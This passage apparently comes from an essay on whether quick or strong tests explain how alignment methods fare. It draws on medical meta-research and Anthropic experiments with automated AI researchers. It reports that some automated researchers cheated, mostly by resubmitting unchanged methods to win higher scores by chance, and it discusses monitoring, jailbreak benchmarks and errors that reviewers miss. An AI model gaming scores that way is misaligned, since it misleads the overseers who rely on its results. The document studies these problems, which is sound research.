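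| Activation steering | May 2023 | May 2023 | 2024 | Change behaviour without training | Useful in investigations, unreliable as a control |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | Stop a model from learning a bad habit in training | In use as a backup, but the habit can return |

The date of the first test explains almost none of the difference in outcomes. Seven of the nine methods were first tested in the year they were proposed, and these seven include both the clearest failure and the most widely used method.

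The outcomes in the table fit the strength explanation better than the speed explanation. People usually changed their minds after a test included a new condition. The new condition was a distracting word for CCS, a better baseline for SAEs, and, for inoculation prompting, a search for prompts that bring the habit back. Researchers could have tried all three in the first month. For debate, better debaters explain some of the difference in results.

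Time did matter when a strong test needed something that didn't exist yet, as with training language models through debate in 2018. In such cases, a quick result probably comes from a weak test.

### Why the table gives no survival rate

CCS, constitutional AI, steering and inoculation prompting each had an independent test within about a year of being proposed, and three of the four are still in use. Four other methods went longer without one, and people still use or develop all of them.

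These numbers are too small to compare. If three out of four methods survive, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A stricter definition of survival would also reduce the count to two out of four, because steering has failed as a dependable control.

The nine methods are also all well known, so the count misses failed ideas that got little attention. This distorts the comparison if quickly tested ideas are more likely to fail unnoticed, and nobody knows whether they are.

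Another problem is that easily tested ideas get more tests per year. Suppose two methods have equally serious faults, and each independent test has a 20% chance of exposing them. A method tested four times a year has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of having its faults exposed within three years, compared with 49% for a method tested once a year. The second method will look more reliable because it has been tested less.

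Age, however, makes the newest methods look better, because they have had less time to fail. Inoculation prompting is a year old, while preference training is nine. Even with four tests a year, a faulty one-year-old method has a 41% chance of still looking sound. Comparing methods by the number of serious tests they have faced would be fairer than comparing them by age, but nobody keeps such a count.

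Finally, ideas that are easy to test often claim less. Suppose modest claims hold up 60% of the time and ambitious ones 10%, no matter how quickly they are tested. If 80% of the quickly tested ideas make modest claims but only 20% of the slowly tested ones do, the quick group will hold up 50% of the time and the slow group 20%. Quick testing would then seem to make ideas two and a half times as likely to hold up, although it has no effect in this example.

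### Evidence from other fields

Many machine-learning defences against hostile inputs passed their authors' tests and then failed stronger ones. The data on speed are better in medicine, because researchers have compared large numbers of studies in fields that move at different rates.

John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos suspected that controversial results attract both scientists and editors. If so, the most extreme claims in both directions should appear early in fields that can produce results quickly. Ioannidis and Trikalinos tested this in *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005).

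Their fast field was research on whether particular genes are linked to diseases, where scientists can often reuse existing samples. Their slow field was randomised trials of treatments. They collected 44 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) of genetic research and 37 of treatment trials. These covered 534 genetic studies and 384 trials, according to their conference abstract, *Early extreme contradictory estimates in published research*. For each question, they recalculated the combined result at the end of every year and recorded when the most extreme results appeared.

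In the genetic research, the most favourable result ever published appeared at the first assessment in 22 cases, and the least favourable in 10. At the second assessment, the least favourable result appeared in 15 cases and the most favourable in 5. So an exaggerated claim was often followed soon after by an exaggerated refutation, a pattern not found in the trials.

Studies in genetics, the fast field, also usually disagreed most early on. Disagreement peaked within the first two assessments for 31 of 40 genetic questions, compared with 15 of 32 questions about treatments. The genetic results then tended to converge.

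This supports caution about early verdicts of both kinds, but it doesn't show that speed causes the swings. Genetic studies of this sort search existing data for possible links, whereas a trial tests a treatment that researchers already have reason to think works. The fast field therefore probably also had lower odds of success and weaker tests.

Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis (2011), in *Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon*, later analysed 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease to study which results get published. They estimated that a first study without a significant result was 44% as likely to be published as one with a significant result. For later replications the figure was 84%, and its difference from 100% could have been due to chance.

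They also found a bias against the original finding in the two years after it came out. Among early replications without a significant result, those that leaned the same way as the first study were about 73% as likely to appear as those that leaned against it, though the uncertainty is wide (55% to 96%). Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment research has a similar bias, but if it does, people will hear about a striking refutation of a famous method sooner than about a dull result that mildly supports it.

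Swings of this kind aren't necessarily a sign of bad science. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* argues from a simulation that publishing mainly significant results can work well, but it assumes that researchers keep testing the current consensus. That assumption fails when everyone has dropped a method, because nobody runs new studies that could correct the last one.

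Speed can also weaken the work directly. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2024) studied biologists who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a public database that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could judge quality without relying on citations or opinions.

They estimated how important each project would have looked in advance, using facts such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with projects at the 10th. The more important projects were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

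Competition probably caused much of the decline in quality for important proteins, though these proteins might also be harder to study. To separate the two explanations, Hill and Stein looked at human proteins, which attract more competition but were slightly less complex on average than the others. The work on them was more than 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. The link between importance and low quality was also weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to map many proteins, and who had less reason to race for credit.

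Other teams later repaired most of the damage, but they usually had to rerun the experiment. Hill and Stein estimated that these repairs had cost $1.9 billion to $5.5 billion since 1971. Their 2025 version widened the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

The study measured how well scientists carried out their work, not whether their results replicate. It also concerns scientists who rush because they fear losing a race to publish, which doesn't describe a team that stops after two weeks to ask whether a project is worth continuing. But such races may well happen in alignment research, where two groups published inoculation prompting in the same month. If a team leaves out a strong baseline for fear that another team will publish first, its haste has weakened the test, and speed and strength are no longer separate explanations.

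### What cheaper tests change

Automated research could make experiments take so little time and labour that researchers no longer have to choose between many quick tests and a few careful ones. The largest trial so far in alignment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying hostile instructions hidden in data.

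Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier work, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the result to a separate system for scoring. Each researcher had to finalize its paper before any results came in, so it couldn't change its explanation afterward. The researchers shared their results and code, then tried again.

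For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 10% of three gaps scores 34%, although the ordinary average is 47%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

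Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each problem hidden. They ran further checks with Petri, an automated tool that tries to get a model to behave badly over several turns of conversation, and applied the best methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains mostly survived the other checks.

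Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible benchmarks. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated researchers made about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

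Making 150 attempts also inflates the best score. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the top scorer would still appear more than 2.5 standard deviations better than it was. Monitoring of all 1,601 methods found 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them the automated researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Another experiment shows how a quick test can lose its strength. When a team worked on hidden instructions with only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others the team hadn't seen. Three other teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each and proposed 1,188 methods in total. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but on average their winning methods had almost no effect on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

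Many quick tests didn't produce a reliable method when the tests were all the same. The teams did much better when a method had to satisfy several different benchmarks at once, as we would expect if the strength of the test explained the outcomes.

Even the full set of benchmarks was only a rough guide to which method was best. For two problems, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from the bottom, middle and top of the benchmark rankings. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is safer), a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The top-ranked method was therefore no better than one that most teams would have discarded. The researchers caution that four methods for each of two problems are too few to show a general pattern.

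*Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an earlier, larger Anthropic experiment with a similar outcome. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with help from a weaker one. Two people had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance otherwise lost by using the weak teacher. After five more days, the copies reached 97%, for about $18,000.

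Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (94%), but less well on programming tasks (47%). It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. Anthropic doesn't consider this result conclusive, because it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method. It concludes that the main difficulty in alignment research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

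Making ideas easier to test may not help unusual ones much either. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues started five automated researchers from five different human ideas, but their attempts had become similar within about 20 tries. A process that rewards quick gains tends to settle on whatever works first, as critics of quick verdicts fear.

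In searches on two problems, a judge allowed only surprising proposals. The winning method for power seeking was much safer under Petri than the one from the ordinary search, but the winning method for sycophancy was worse. This is slight evidence that the ordinary search sometimes misses good ideas.

One part of the August study tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two scores aren't fully comparable because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an unseen test.

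Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks because those make success measurable. They say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge, such as finding out what a model really knows, which was the purpose of CCS. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through further training on other tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to contain mistakes that people are especially bad at catching. Training rewards a model for work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones reviewers miss. Some mistakes will also be unlike those humans make. A person would probably not name a file "scheming_test.py" when the test is supposed to be hidden from the model taking it, but an automated researcher might. Copies of one model also share the same training, so a hundred of them may agree for the same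 bad reason.

Automated tests that are easy to run therefore help most with the kinds of ideas that researchers already tested quickly. Researchers will probably soon learn a lot about reducing sycophancy on benchmarks, but little more about whether they can use debate to supervise work that nobody can check.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could separate the effect of a test's speed from the effect of its strength if they planned the comparison in advance. They would start with a public register where anyone with a new method would record the date, the method's purpose and what result would count as success, before running any experiment. The register would include dull ideas and ideas that failed in a week, which published papers mostly leave out.

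People other than the proposers would then set a weak test and a strong test for each idea. The testers would first try both on methods already known to be good or bad, to estimate how often each test gives the wrong result. They would test a random half of the ideas within three months and the other half after two years. Random timing would stop the simple, modest ideas from all ending up in the quick group.

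The most important step would come a few years later, when new testers would retest a random sample of the rejected ideas on the models of that time. Ordinary revivals can't replace this, because enthusiasts choose which ideas to revive. A random sample would give the first real estimate of how many good ideas a field rejects.

Re-tests of the rejected ideas would have to be very good. Suppose 5% of those ideas work, and the testers use a strong test like the one in the example above. Of every 1,000 ideas, 40 working ones and about 48 useless ones would pass, so just over half of the ideas that passed would be useless. If each idea had to pass two independent strong tests, 32 working ideas and two or three useless ones would pass.

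The study would also have to be large. To detect a difference between 12.5% of rejected ideas being good in one group and 5% in the other, researchers would need to re-examine about 220 from each, even if the re-tests were always correct. Alignment researchers have probably never properly tested that many distinct ideas. Automated researchers could test enough methods, since Chen and colleagues already recorded 1,601 with descriptions fixed in advance, and their audit of middling methods was a small step towards re-testing the rejected ones. But many of those methods were variations on a few techniques, so researchers could learn little from a sample of them about ideas as different as debate and SAEs.

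If early and late verdicts from the same strong test were wrong equally often, speed would be harmless. If researchers rejected more ideas that later worked when they relied on early verdicts, the critics of quick verdicts would be right, and the size of the difference would help researchers decide how long to wait before giving up on an idea.
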